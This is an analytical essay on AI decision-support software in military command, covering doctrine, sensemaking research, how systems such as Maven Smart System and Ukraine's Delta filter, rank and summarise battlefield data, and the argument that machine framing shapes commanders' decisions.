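# Who interprets the battlefield first: AI decision support and military command

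## What interpretation means in military command

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses AI to gather, organise and present information, or to recommend options, for a human who decides. Military headquarters use such systems to pick out vehicles in drone and satellite images, combine reports from many sensors, and rank and summarise the findings for officers. The best known is the Maven Smart System (MSS), which the American company Palantir built. Its users include NATO and the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world. An AI-DSS leaves the firing to people, unlike machines that select and attack targets by themselves, which raise other questions and have their own literature.

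Armies want decision-support software because they have too much data and too little time. According to the U.S. Army's *Data Enabled Decision Making* (2022), Army personnel receive more data than they can turn into information or knowledge. In the U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), General Christopher LaNeve, the service's vice chief of staff, adds that constant observation and deadlier weapons leave less time to decide, though he also calls war "a human contest of wills" in which judgment still counts. These two points are in slight tension. Software that picks forty images out of forty thousand saves an officer hours of work, but it also determines which images are worth looking at before the officer has seen any of them.

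Interpretation means deciding from observations what is there, what it is doing and why it matters to the mission. Whether having a machine do the first part of this work changes anything important depends on the commander's role.

### Command, intent and the commander's questions

The standard American account of what interpretation means in command is in ADP 6-0, the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), which replaced the 2012 edition. The 2019 text remains the reference. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph published in August 2026, still quotes its definition of mission command.

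U.S. Army doctrine defines command and control as the authority and direction that a properly designated commander exercises over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. The Army gives command authority to an individual officer, never to a headquarters, and that officer answers for everything the unit does or fails to do. The officer can delegate authority but not responsibility. Control means regulating the force by collecting and displaying information, comparing events with the plan, and making adjustments. The Army regards command as mainly an art and control as mainly a science.

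An AI-DSS affects command as well as control because it informs how commanders understand the situation. The Army lists understanding first among the things commanders themselves must do in an operation. Visualising an outcome, describing it to others and directing forces towards it all come later and depend on that understanding.

American commanders are supposed to practise mission command, stating the purpose and leaving subordinates to decide how to achieve it. The idea descends from the Prussian *Auftragstaktik*, which reformers worked out in the decades after Napoleon beat Prussia at Jena. They had noticed that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The U.S. Army likewise holds today that no single person ever knows enough to make every important decision, and that the subordinate close to the fighting often has the better grasp of it. The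 case for letting subordinates decide therefore rests on a claim about interpretation, and it holds as long as the person nearest the fighting has the best reading of it.

The commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, keeps these separate decisions directed at the same goal. One of the Army's models is an April 1864 letter in which Ulysses Grant asked William Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and get as far as he could into the enemy's country. Grant declined to lay down a plan of campaign, telling Sherman he would "leave you free to execute it in your own way". A modern intent should fit in a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. Commanders write it themselves. Field Marshal Slim recalled that in the dozens of operation orders issued in his name during the Second World War, the intention was the one part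 he drafted himself.

A commander also gives the staff a list of the information he or she needs in order to decide, called the commander's critical information requirements (CCIR). Some items concern the enemy and the surroundings, such as whether the armoured reserve has left its woods. Others concern the commander's own force, such as how much bridging equipment still works. The U.S. Army wants the list short, tied to decisions the commander expects to face, and open to change as the operation goes on. The list is in effect a filter, and it is much older than any of the software. Army doctrine forbids commanders to delegate their CCIR, intent, mission statement or planning guidance.

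No one can list in advance every question that will turn out to matter. The Army uses the term "exceptional information" for facts that would have been on the list if anyone had foreseen them. Because the list does not cover these facts, subordinates have to interpret what they see, and they must understand the commander's intent well enough to recognize when something nobody asked about has become urgent. The rule is to report when in doubt.

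### How a headquarters turns reports into a picture

The U.S. Army's *Information* (ADP 3-13, 2023) describes how observation becomes understanding. Processing turns data, meaning any signal or observation, into information. Analysis turns information into knowledge, and human judgment turns knowledge into understanding. For example, a scout's camera might register shapes in a treeline. Processing identifies them as an enemy platoon moving into an assault position at a particular grid reference. Analysis adds that units use such positions just before they attack. A person must then judge whether this is the attack that matters and what to do about it.

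An Army example shows how two commanders can interpret the same observation differently without either misreading it. A company commander sees an enemy platoon move into an assault position and thinks it is leading the main attack. The battalion commander, who has other reports from the area, thinks the movement is a feint.

The two manuals also define information differently. In 2019 the U.S. Army described it as data that had been organised and processed to give context for analysis. In 2023 it described information as data to which a receiver assigns meaning, and the receiver can be a person or an automated system, including one that uses AI. Humans still take the final step to understanding, but a machine may now assign meaning at an early stage, for example by interpreting some shapes in a treeline as an enemy platoon.

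Staff do most of the interpretation before the commander's briefing. Ahead of an operation, the intelligence staff study the terrain, the weather and the enemy, and outline the plans the enemy could follow, usually singling out the most likely and the most dangerous. They mark places on the map where movement would show which plan the enemy has chosen. Once the operation starts, they check incoming reports against those outlines and work to answer the commander's questions about the enemy, while the operations staff track where friendly units are, what they can still do and how far events have departed from the plan. Both keep running estimates, which they update as reports arrive. The staff use this work to produce the common operational picture, a shared display of relevant information, and the briefing that goes with it.

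Commanders reach understanding by applying judgment to their picture of the battlefield. The U.S. Army warns them that this picture can be wrong because reports come late, people report badly, or the enemy is trying to deceive them. Doctrine therefore calls for commanders to go forward and look for themselves. When Matthew Ridgway took over the retreating Eighth Army in Korea in December 1950, he planned to hear General MacArthur's estimate and then his new staff's. He would then visit every commander in his battle area and judge each man's resolve from his face before deciding whether to hold or attack.

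Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, describe staff work as still laborious. Planners collect and filter data by hand, reconcile spreadsheets and reformat documents. Separate computer systems delay sharing, and slides go out of date as the battle changes. Matei and Reed also argue that the planning process has always reduced the information it passes on. Planners filter for the threats that matter to the next stage, and the final order carries only essential tasks. They consider this filtering a strength, citing the organisational communication researchers Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis on the finding that extra information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. Commanders at a briefing therefore see a filtered account of the battlefield, and one school of thought holds that no commander has ever seen it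 unfiltered.

Even a radio message can combine observation and interpretation in one sentence. The U.S. Army teaches cooperation between commanders with an episode from 17 January 1991, the day after the air campaign against Iraq began. Lieutenant General Frederick Franks of VII Corps heard from his chief of staff that 55 Iraqi tanks had crossed the Kuwaiti border and were engaging Egyptian troops in "what may be the beginnings of an Iraqi preemptive strike". The number of tanks and their heading were observations, but the pre-emptive strike was a guess about their purpose. Two of Franks's subordinates, listening on the same radio net, reacted at once. One alerted two attack helicopter battalions, and the other had already ordered a unit forward to make contact and see what was happening.

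### How people make sense of what they see

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described conflict as a cycle in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts. People usually cite this "OODA loop" to argue for completing the cycle faster than the enemy, and Matei and Reed find the same aim in the Defense Department's strategy for linking command and control across the services. Boyd cared most about orienting. In the diagram he drew in the 1990s, orientation is the most crowded box. It combines culture, inheritance, past experience and new information, and arrows run from it back to observation as well as forward to decision and action. People's existing beliefs about a situation steer where they look, and often let them act without a separate decision. If Boyd was right, commanders who let a machine observe for them will find it hard to keep all of the orienting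 for themselves.

The psychologist Gary Klein reached a similar view by interviewing fire officers in the 1980s. He and his colleagues looked for cases where commanders compared options at the scene of a fire, and found few. Experienced officers recognised the situation as a familiar type, and so knew which cues to watch, what should happen next, what goal was sensible and what action usually worked. They imagined carrying out the action, changed it if it seemed likely to go wrong, and took the first one that seemed good enough. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making.

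Gary Klein's *Sources of Power* (1998) describes a lieutenant whose crew were spraying water on what looked like a kitchen fire. The living room was too hot and the fire too quiet for a kitchen fire, though nobody would have recorded the quietness in a report. He ordered everyone out without quite knowing why, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The fire was in the basement beneath them.

The U.S. Army has adopted much of this thinking. It quotes Klein in ADP 6-0, describes intuitive decision-making as assessing the situation more than comparing options, and expects commanders to rely on it in large-scale combat, when time is short. It also tells them to add whatever analysis time allows. Still, if commanders under pressure decide as Klein's fire officers did, they have mostly made their decision once they have judged what kind of situation they are in.

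In 2007, Gary Klein, Jennifer Phillips, Erica Rall and Deborah Peluso proposed the data/frame theory of sensemaking. A frame is the set of categories, priorities and story through which someone understands a situation. A few early facts suggest a frame, which then determines which further facts count as data. People fill the gaps with what the frame leads them to expect. When something does not fit, they may extend the frame or explain the odd fact away as a faulty sensor or a confused report. They may also begin to doubt the frame, compare it with rivals and build another. According to the theory, experts reason in much the same way as novices, but they have more and richer frames, so they have firmer expectations and more chances to be surprised.

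The defenders of Sicily in July 1943 used a frame to fill gaps in their information. High winds had blown American paratroopers far from their drop zones, and small groups of them attacked whatever they came across. In the U.S. Army's account, German and Italian commanders interpreted each report of paratroopers as part of a massed airborne assault. The most exaggerated reports put the attackers at ten times their real number. Some commanders counterattacked where there was no enemy, and others surrendered to forces much smaller than their own.

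Software could make this problem worse or better. A person who receives a ready-made frame, with the supporting facts on display and the rest filtered out, will meet fewer facts that might undermine it than a person who builds the frame from loose reports. But software can also turn up odd facts that a tired analyst would have skipped. Pfaff opens with a case in which a model flags a group of armoured vehicles as anomalous because they stand too far apart for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. The soldiers in the operations centre then ask whether the vehicles are a feint or a screen for something more valuable nearby.

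### Which part of the work the machine takes

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They divided what automation can do into four stages and pointed out that a designer can choose how much to automate each stage independently.

| Stage | What automation does | With a column of vehicles |
|---|---|---|
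| Acquiring information | Directs sensors; sorts, highlights or filters what they register | Finds the column in drone video and moves the clip to the top of the queue |
| Analysing information | Combines signals, draws inferences, predicts, summarises | Labels the column as artillery preparing to fire |
| Selecting a decision | Lists options, narrows them or recommends one | Recommends a strike |
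| Acting | Carries out the choice | Transmits the fire order |

Parasuraman and his colleagues noticed that, within the acquiring stage, sorting and highlighting leave the raw material in view, while filtering may not. If filtering hides material, the operator cannot tell what the machine removed.

Most of the argument about keeping a "human in the loop" concerns selecting a decision and acting on it. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, for instance, called for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, which mainly concerns whether someone can approve, refuse or stop an attack. Machine-first interpretation happens earlier, while the system is acquiring and analysing information. A headquarters can follow every rule about approving strikes and still let a machine choose what the approving officer looks at and how it is labelled.

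Parasuraman and his colleagues thought designers could heavily automate information gathering and analysis if the automation was reliable, but they urged more caution about automating high-risk decisions. That ordering makes sense if analysis is only one input to a decision somebody makes later, but it makes less sense if Klein is right that recognising the situation largely determines the decision.

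### One column, read twice

Matei and Reed begin their article with a scene set east of Bakhmut, in Ukraine. A brigade intelligence officer, Captain Shevchenko, is looking at an uncluttered display of enemy markers, threat levels and confidence scores, which software has produced from terabytes of drone footage. The alert that matters to him concerns a suspected armoured column that has halted three kilometres to the north. Heat signatures confirm that troops have dismounted, and the system flags the site as a possible artillery staging point, based on logistical patterns. He requests a strike without going through the full feeds.

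This is machine-first interpretation, in which a person sees the evidence after a machine has classified, ranked or summarised it. When the captain first learns of the vehicles, the machine has already described them as a column that is probably armoured and may be about to support guns.

In human-first interpretation, a person forms a view of the evidence before seeing a machine's interpretation of it. If the captain first watches a minute of the same footage without labels, he sees vehicles stopped in a line and people climbing out. He may well think of artillery, but he may also think of a breakdown, a fuel stop or a lost unit. Each possibility would lead him to look for different evidence, such as ammunition crates, a tanker or a man with a map. When he then sees the software's label, he can compare it with his own ideas.

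The captain's own reading might be worse. It would certainly be slower, and if there are guns, they may fire while he is thinking. Pfaff says AI shifts the human role from assembling the picture to interpreting what it means. The column suggests that these two jobs are hard to separate, since "artillery staging point" was already in the picture when it reached the captain. In both versions, though, the captain requests the strike, so a rule that requires only human approval treats them the same.

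## How software filters, ranks and frames battlefield information

Software had processed the drone footage in several stages before the words "artillery staging point" appeared on Captain Shevchenko's screen. Each stage discarded some of what the camera had recorded, following rules that engineers, staff officers and AI companies had chosen without this column in mind.

An invented example illustrates the stages. At 4:10 a.m., a drone films a long truck parked partly under trees. The truck is a rocket launcher, but nobody on the drone's side knows that yet.

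### From the camera to the map

The video first has to reach the system. US Central Command's installation of Maven Smart System (MSS) drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added many since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The system lacks data from any source that nobody has connected. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) found in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that much of the data the American military holds on its own forces sits in individual units' spreadsheets and slides. The owners are often reluctant to share it because outsiders might misunderstand it or find mistakes.

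The rules at this stage come partly from the data's owners and partly from the engineers who build the connections. Commanders can ask for a list of the feeds, but on the map, a valley that no connected sensor has covered looks much like a valley with no enemy in it, unless someone has added a layer showing sensor coverage.

The older arrangement also left out a great deal. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some American drones filmed around the clock, and no one watched the recordings. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of its images. Realistically, most of that material would have gone unexamined unless software examined it first.

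Next, the system assigns the truck a category from its ontology, a fixed set of object types and relations. It might record the truck as a "vehicle" with a position, a time, a side and a link to the drone that filmed it. An officer can then search for every vehicle seen near a certain bridge since midnight. The ontology works badly for observations that fit none of its fields. For example, the drone pilot might think the ground around the truck looks too tidy. The pilot can type that into a comment box, if there is one, but the later stages probably won't use it.

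Designers can let software show uncertainty. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a *New York Times* report from command posts that use Ukraine's Delta software, describes drone video with coloured frames around objects. Green means Russian equipment, blue means Ukrainian forces, and orange means that the two are hard to tell apart. Without orange, the software would have to label every vehicle Russian or Ukrainian, and the officer would not know which labels were uncertain.

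Engineers generally write the ontology with a military project team, which can be very small. The team behind NATO's version of MSS has eight people, according to AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. Users also have some say. The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* describes plans for a course that teaches staff to build their own tools in MSS with little or no programming. Commanders can look up which categories exist but have little reason to think about missing ones.

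The ontology supplies the category, and a detector, which is an image-recognition model, determines whether the truck goes into it. The detector gives each shape a confidence score, and the system reports the shape only if the score clears a threshold. According to *Detection Settings*, the manual for a commercial, non-military product from Linker Vision, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the detector to miss more real objects, and lowering it has the opposite effect. Users of that product can set a different threshold for each type of object.

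Some invented numbers, purely for illustration, show how much depends on this setting. Suppose a sector contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of launchers caught | 90% | 70% |
| Share of other objects wrongly flagged | 2% | 0.2% |
| True alerts | 90 | 70 |
| False alerts | 198 | about 20 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 30 |
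| Chance that an alert is a launcher | 31% | 78% |

The two per cent rate applies to the 9,900 objects that are not launchers, so it produces more than twice as many false alerts as true ones. The stricter setting removes 178 false alerts but misses 20 more launchers, which means it avoids about nine false alerts for each additional launcher missed. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much damage one launcher can do and how busy the analysts are. A commander answers this sort of question when writing the CCIR, but here someone in another country may have already answered it months earlier by choosing a number in a settings menu.

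An officer who gets the stricter setting will probably think the system has improved, since almost four in five alerts are now correct. But thirty launchers are missing from the map, and nothing on the screen shows this. The best setting also varies by location. If the sector held 10 launchers instead of 100, the looser threshold would give 9 true alerts and about 200 false ones.

MSS puts a yellow box around each detection, and analysts remain responsible for reviewing the labels. This review works well against false alerts, because analysts can look at each one. It does much less to catch missed launchers, which have no box. People can still notice when a detector is performing badly overall. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) found that soldiers of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which developed MSS through a series of exercises, switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy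 falling. But they can't rely on confidence scores to warn them, because, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out, a detector can report a wrong answer with high confidence.

If the truck clears the threshold, the system compares it with other reports, such as a radar detection of something moving in the same wood at five past four and an intercept that places an enemy radio nearby. This process is known as fusion. *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, an October 2026 article from the Chinese military's news site 中国军网 about the American use of Maven, breaks fusion into aligning reports in time and space, removing redundant ones and correcting conflicts. The article is an outsider's account of MSS, but its description would fit most fusion software.

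Removing duplicate reports and correcting inconsistent ones both discard evidence. If the radar shows a moving vehicle and the camera shows a parked one, there may be two trucks, but a rule that merges all reports within 200 metres and ten minutes of each other will put one symbol on the map. Missed duplicates can also mislead. If an analyst's written report describes a drone video the software already has, and the software counts the report as a second source, confidence that the truck is there rises without any new evidence. The engineers who write the matching rules decide in advance how the software handles such cases.

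Good fusion can also reveal what people would have missed. Méheut and Konovalova report that, in one case, Delta combined scattered sightings that meant nothing on their own and revealed a hidden Russian artillery crew.

An officer first sees the merged symbol, and whether he can get back to the reports behind it depends on the product. In Delta, clicking on a Russian howitzer opens a record of when it was first seen, how often it has been attacked and by which units. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that officers will check less often because they assume the system has already cross-checked everything.

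### Which object comes first

The truck is now one symbol among hundreds, so the system ranks them. In this example, the system gives the truck (object A) a threat score of 0.9, because launchers are dangerous, and a confidence of 0.5, because trees hide half of it. Object B, an ordinary armoured vehicle in plain view, gets a threat score of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.95. The scores are again invented for illustration, as are the two rules for combining them.

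| | Threat | Confidence | Threat × confidence | 0.7 × threat + 0.3 × confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Object B | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.635 |

Multiplying the scores ranks B first, while the weighted sum ranks A first. Neither rule contains an error. Multiplication discounts a threat by the chance that it isn't real, so half-hidden launchers rank lower. The weighted sum lets a high threat score offset doubt, and with these scores A ranks first whenever threat gets more than about 53% of the weight.

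Both rules sometimes give strange results. Under the weighted sum, an object with the maximum threat score and zero confidence would score 0.7 and rank above B, a vehicle that is almost certainly there. Multiplication ranks the launcher below B, even though the sensible response to a half-hidden launcher is probably to send the drone back for another look. Things to strike and things to look at again should be ordered differently, so they need separate rankings.

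Ranking does not formally remove any entries, but an officer with time for twenty will not reach the twenty-first. The ranking weights therefore partly serve the function of the commander's critical information requirements (CCIR), which the U.S. Army forbids commanders to delegate. The finished list does not show the weights, so a commander has to ask what they were. Weights that came with the software reflect someone else's priorities, but if the staff set them to match the commander's, the software could apply those priorities more consistently than tired people would.

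MSS ranks responses as well as targets. According to CSIS, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could carry out a strike, and the operator compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, which are shown on the screen.

### Summaries and suggested plans

A language model can turn the ranked list into prose such as "Probable rocket artillery has moved into the woods north of the river, consistent with preparation for a strike." This sentence is easy to understand, but it renders a confidence of 0.5 as "probable", omits object B and adds a purpose that no sensor recorded. Human briefers do the same, as Franks's chief of staff did when briefing him on 55 Iraqi tanks, but Franks knew his chief of staff and could ask him what the briefing was based on.

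Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop possible courses of action. CSIS reports that Palantir also gives users of the Maven Smart System tools for querying documents they upload and building their own assistants. Interpreting intent goes well beyond sorting information, since it is most of what intelligence staff used to do before a briefing.

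The wording of a summary depends on the instructions in the prompt, the records the software passes to the model and the company that trained the model. When CSIS wrote, Anthropic's Claude powered the language functions of MSS, but the Pentagon was in a dispute with the company over contract terms and had told its contractors to remove the model, an order Anthropic was contesting in court. NATO's system works with models from France's Mistral and America's Meta, among others. Two headquarters with identical data could therefore read different accounts of the same wood, and a change of supplier could alter what a commander reads even if nothing has changed on the ground.

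A commander can check a summary if it links to its sources, but checking uses up the time the summary was meant to save. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would limit language models to narrow tasks where made-up content is easier to control, such as preparing versions of documents that allies are allowed to see.

The last stage produces plans. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a paper by South Korean defence researchers, proposes software that would interpret the higher headquarters' plan with a language model, analyse the terrain and the enemy, develop courses of action and test them in simulated battles. The simulation's designers would decide what counts as winning. The commander would see the plans that did well, but might never hear of those the software dropped early or never generated.

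Park and colleagues acknowledge that if the analysis of the enemy is wrong, the plans built on it may fail and put troops at greater risk. Suppose that, in the invented case, the summary describes launchers preparing to fire. The software might offer three plans: strike the wood, move out of range or jam the launchers' radios. All three assume the launcher is real and about to fire, so a commander who chooses freely among them still accepts that interpretation. Somebody who doubted the summary would have to supply a plan for the case where the truck is a decoy.

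Park and colleagues found little public detail about software that plans from start to finish and few public evaluations of it, so it is hard to say how close working systems are to doing this. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think such tools are well suited to allocating aircraft and scheduling sorties, which resembles parcel delivery, but doubt that they can reliably match weapons to targets or plan individual missions without experienced people.

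### Different screens for different users

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define an AI-DSS by six functions. It ingests data, generates information suited to each user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares knowledge with others, and connects directly to existing military systems. The truck example has so far covered only the first two functions, but the other four also affect who sees what.

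MSS displays vary with the user's role and security clearance, as Probasco describes, so two officers at neighbouring desks may see different maps. Users can also rearrange their own displays. A headquarters has more control over this filter than over any other, and a commander who wanted to see raw video before any labels could in principle ask for a display that shows it.

Software also filters information when it is shared. It can remove whatever the recipient isn't cleared to see, and over a poor connection, it can send the items it rates most important first. The officers with poor connections are often those closest to the fighting. Mission command relies on them to notice what headquarters has missed, but their picture of the surrounding area may be the most heavily filtered.

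Automating and interfacing matter after the decision. Once a person approves a strike, MSS can send the target and fire order directly to the artillery's own computer. Nobody has to retype the details, which removes a last chance to notice anything odd. But retyping also causes errors. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe air planners working from separate copies of the same spreadsheet, where a target that has moved to the no-strike list may remain on an old copy and get bombed, which a single up-to-date record would prevent.

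### How the Maven Smart System spread

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its fighting units, beginning with drone video that no one had time to watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over as the main contractor, and the Maven Smart System (MSS) became the platform where officers use the project's detectors alongside many other sources.

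The XVIII Airborne Corps first tried MSS in August 2020, and the trial did not go especially well. Some soldiers at first thought AI was useless for artillery. The corps continued testing in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon, which ran in cycles of about 90 days and involved at least 21 companies. Company engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises, collected their complaints and changed the software for the next round. In the early years, much of the system's rules were therefore set with users present, which is harder to arrange for a system in use around the world.

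By 2022 MSS was central to how the corps chose targets. It had 20,000 users by 2025, and every US combatant command had licences by early 2026. The war with Iran then sped up its growth. A Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make MSS a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands and organisations (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

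The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says that MSS has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). It now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. Replacing many programs with one saves a great deal of copying, but separate systems had the unintended benefit that when two of them disagreed, somebody had to work out why.

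Several headquarters under three- and four-star generals now brief their commanders directly from MSS instead of making slides. Joe O'Callaghan, the Army colonel who led the work at the XVIII Airborne Corps and later directed AI at the imagery agency, says that every commander uses the AI, including those who deny it. In Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, he says, "when you ask them what they're looking at on screen, it's the AI". His pride in the system may color his account, and "every" is surely too strong. But if he is roughly right, software already commonly interprets information before people do in American headquarters.

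### Twenty people for two thousand

The best-known claim about the Maven Smart System (MSS) is that it lets 20 people do the work of 2,000. It comes from Probasco, who reported in 2024 that the XVIII Airborne Corps had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell.

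The comparison was not controlled, since one side was an exercise with practice targets and the other was a war. Probasco does not say whether she measured performance by speed, number of targets, how often the cell was right, or something else. Her evidence came from interviews with people in the corps, the Pentagon and the companies that built the system, and from watching one development exercise in June 2023. The two head counts may not cover the same kinds of job, since the smaller one appears to leave out the company engineers who sat with the soldiers. Satellites, networks and computers also had twenty years to improve between the two, regardless of MSS.

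The claim has also become more definite with repetition. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 people in 2022 did work that had "required" 2,000 in 2003, whereas CSIS links the assessment to exercises in 2023 and 2024. A proper test would give the same scenario to two trained cells, one with MSS and one without, and count the targets each found, missed and wrongly identified.

A large saving is still plausible. Stanley says staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalls spending about 97% of the time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If most of the 2,000 were moving information from one place to another, little human interpretation is lost by removing them, but the loss is greater if many were examining the evidence and sometimes disagreeing about it. The comparison does not show which was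 the case.

Army leaders hope to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people split that work equally and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. In that time, a person could check a label against a picture but would hardly be able to consider whether a launcher is a decoy.

### NATO's version

NATO's operational headquarters chose the Maven Smart System (MSS) in April 2025, when American commands already used it heavily, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). Officials have given several dates for the system's completion. The Joint Warfare Centre, NATO's training centre in Norway, gives the date as 22 June in *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), posted on 12 August. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System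 achieves full operating capability with NATO* dates the first announcement to 30 June. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* mentioned only an initial capability as late as 30 November, but NATO's own statement is the better authority.

NATO says MSS met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, and is now allowed to run on classified networks for real missions as well as exercises. The alliance keeps the data on its own servers and built more than 50 applications into MSS during 2025. In a 2026 exercise, the training centre tested MSS functions that automated parts of the script and the opposing force's responses. If exercises continue this way, officers may learn to read battles on MSS against an enemy whose behaviour MSS partly generates, which would be poor practice for spotting behaviour that the software doesn't predict.

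Everyone in Allied Command Operations can now use the system, but some don't want to. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer in charge of the project, told Forces News that generals and admirals support it and that the resistance comes from the "frozen middle", officers of about his own rank who would rather stick with PowerPoint. He regards their resistance as dangerous. Some of it is surely habit, but these officers have traditionally put together the commander's picture by hand, and they may know things about that work that the software's supporters don't.

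### Ukraine's Delta

Delta began with volunteers from a group called Aerorozvidka, who were flying reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed forces in 2014. They found that targets had often gone by the time word reached the artillery, so they built a shared digital map on which anyone could mark what they had seen. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* dates the software itself to 2016 and its transfer to the defence ministry to 2023. In 2025 the defence minister ordered its use at all levels of the armed forces, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels* credits it with supporting strikes on more than 2,000 targets a day. However, Janes, the defence publisher, noted that another popular program, Kropyva, was still in service and that the date of full integration was unclear.

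People still do more of the early work in Delta than the phrase "AI system" suggests. *Borrow What Works* (Andreasen, 2026) describes an operator watching thirty live videos he has picked from a larger pool. At the command post that Méheut and Konovalova visited, the software flashed a red frame around a running Russian soldier, but a duty officer typed the coordinates into a computer before a marker appeared on the shared map. The software interpreted the scene first for the people in that room, but the information had at least passed through a person before other units saw the marker.

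A battalion chief of staff said the time from reporting a position to the first artillery rounds had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. The regiment's commander remembered long radio exchanges and now opens the map to see "who is where and doing what". Unlike location, what someone is doing is a matter of interpretation, and the commander used to get that interpretation from a person he could question.

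Ukraine is adding more automation. According to the minister's figures in Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025), Delta's detector is 70% accurate and takes an average of 2.2 seconds per detection, but the accuracy figure doesn't separate false alarms from missed vehicles. The defence ministry's AI centre is also testing SPECTR, an assistant that answers commanders' questions from Delta's data. According to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s New SPECTR AI Platform Aims to Outsmart Russian Forces*, it also takes over headquarters tasks and predicts Russian manoeuvres.

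### Chinese plans

There is much less evidence about Chinese systems, and most of it concerns ambitions. Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, writes that the People's Liberation Army sees AI in command decisions as a chance to challenge the lead that American and NATO forces have long held. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published for potential suppliers in 2023 and 2024. Some are for software that automatically correlates intelligence from several sources by the target's location. Others are for ways to predict social unrest, political tensions and the course of events from news and social media.

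These documents show what Chinese officers wanted to buy, not what their headquarters now use. Most of the budgets were small and many of the deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests the requests were for prototypes. The documents are also all public, so any classified projects are missing.

Chinese writers recognize the risks in American software such as Maven. According to the article on 中国军网, Maven's weaknesses include lower accuracy against jamming and camouflage, and so much output that commanders in fast-moving combat may decide less efficiently.

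Probasco and colleagues find that the Chinese military regards decision-support software partly as a way to make up for weaknesses it perceives in its own officers, a motive that is less prominent in the American case. Under American doctrine, commanders trust the subordinate on the spot to read the situation, and software is meant to help with that. The same program could serve either purpose, but an officer whose superiors bought it because they doubted his judgement would probably find the software hard to overrule.

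## The view that machine framing takes over the first act of command

Some critics regard interpretation as the first act of command, and they think headquarters are handing it to software without noticing. An officer who finds the software hard to overrule still signs the orders, but these critics think the signature matters less than it seems to, because the most important choice came earlier, when the software described the situation.

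The responses commanders consider depend on what they believe the situation is. Captain Shevchenko, whose screen shows a possible artillery staging point, can strike the column, watch it or leave it to someone else. If he had believed it was a fuel stop, he might have had a drone follow the tanker back to its depot. He is still allowed to do that, but he is unlikely to think of it. So whoever interprets a situation also limits what others can decide about it, and a commander who receives a finished frame is mostly approving a choice that has already been narrowed.

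A commander can always refuse what the system proposes, but refusing cannot add a launcher that the system left off the list. Similarly, the person who writes a committee's agenda can have more influence than the members who vote on it. Refusing also takes more work than accepting, because the commander has to find a reason to doubt an entry that comes with a confidence score.

Gary Klein's work on fire officers strengthens the argument because it suggests that recognising a situation largely settles what to do. If the same is true of military commanders, a machine that recognises the situation for them also makes most of the decision.

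### Who makes the argument

*The Command Singularity*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer genxtechwriter, presents the boldest version of this view. It defines the "singularity" as the point at which machines interpret events faster than people can check the interpretations, people encounter events only after a system has framed them, and the commander's authority depends on the machine's framing. Past that point, in the essay's words, command becomes "the final approver of a world the machine has already built".

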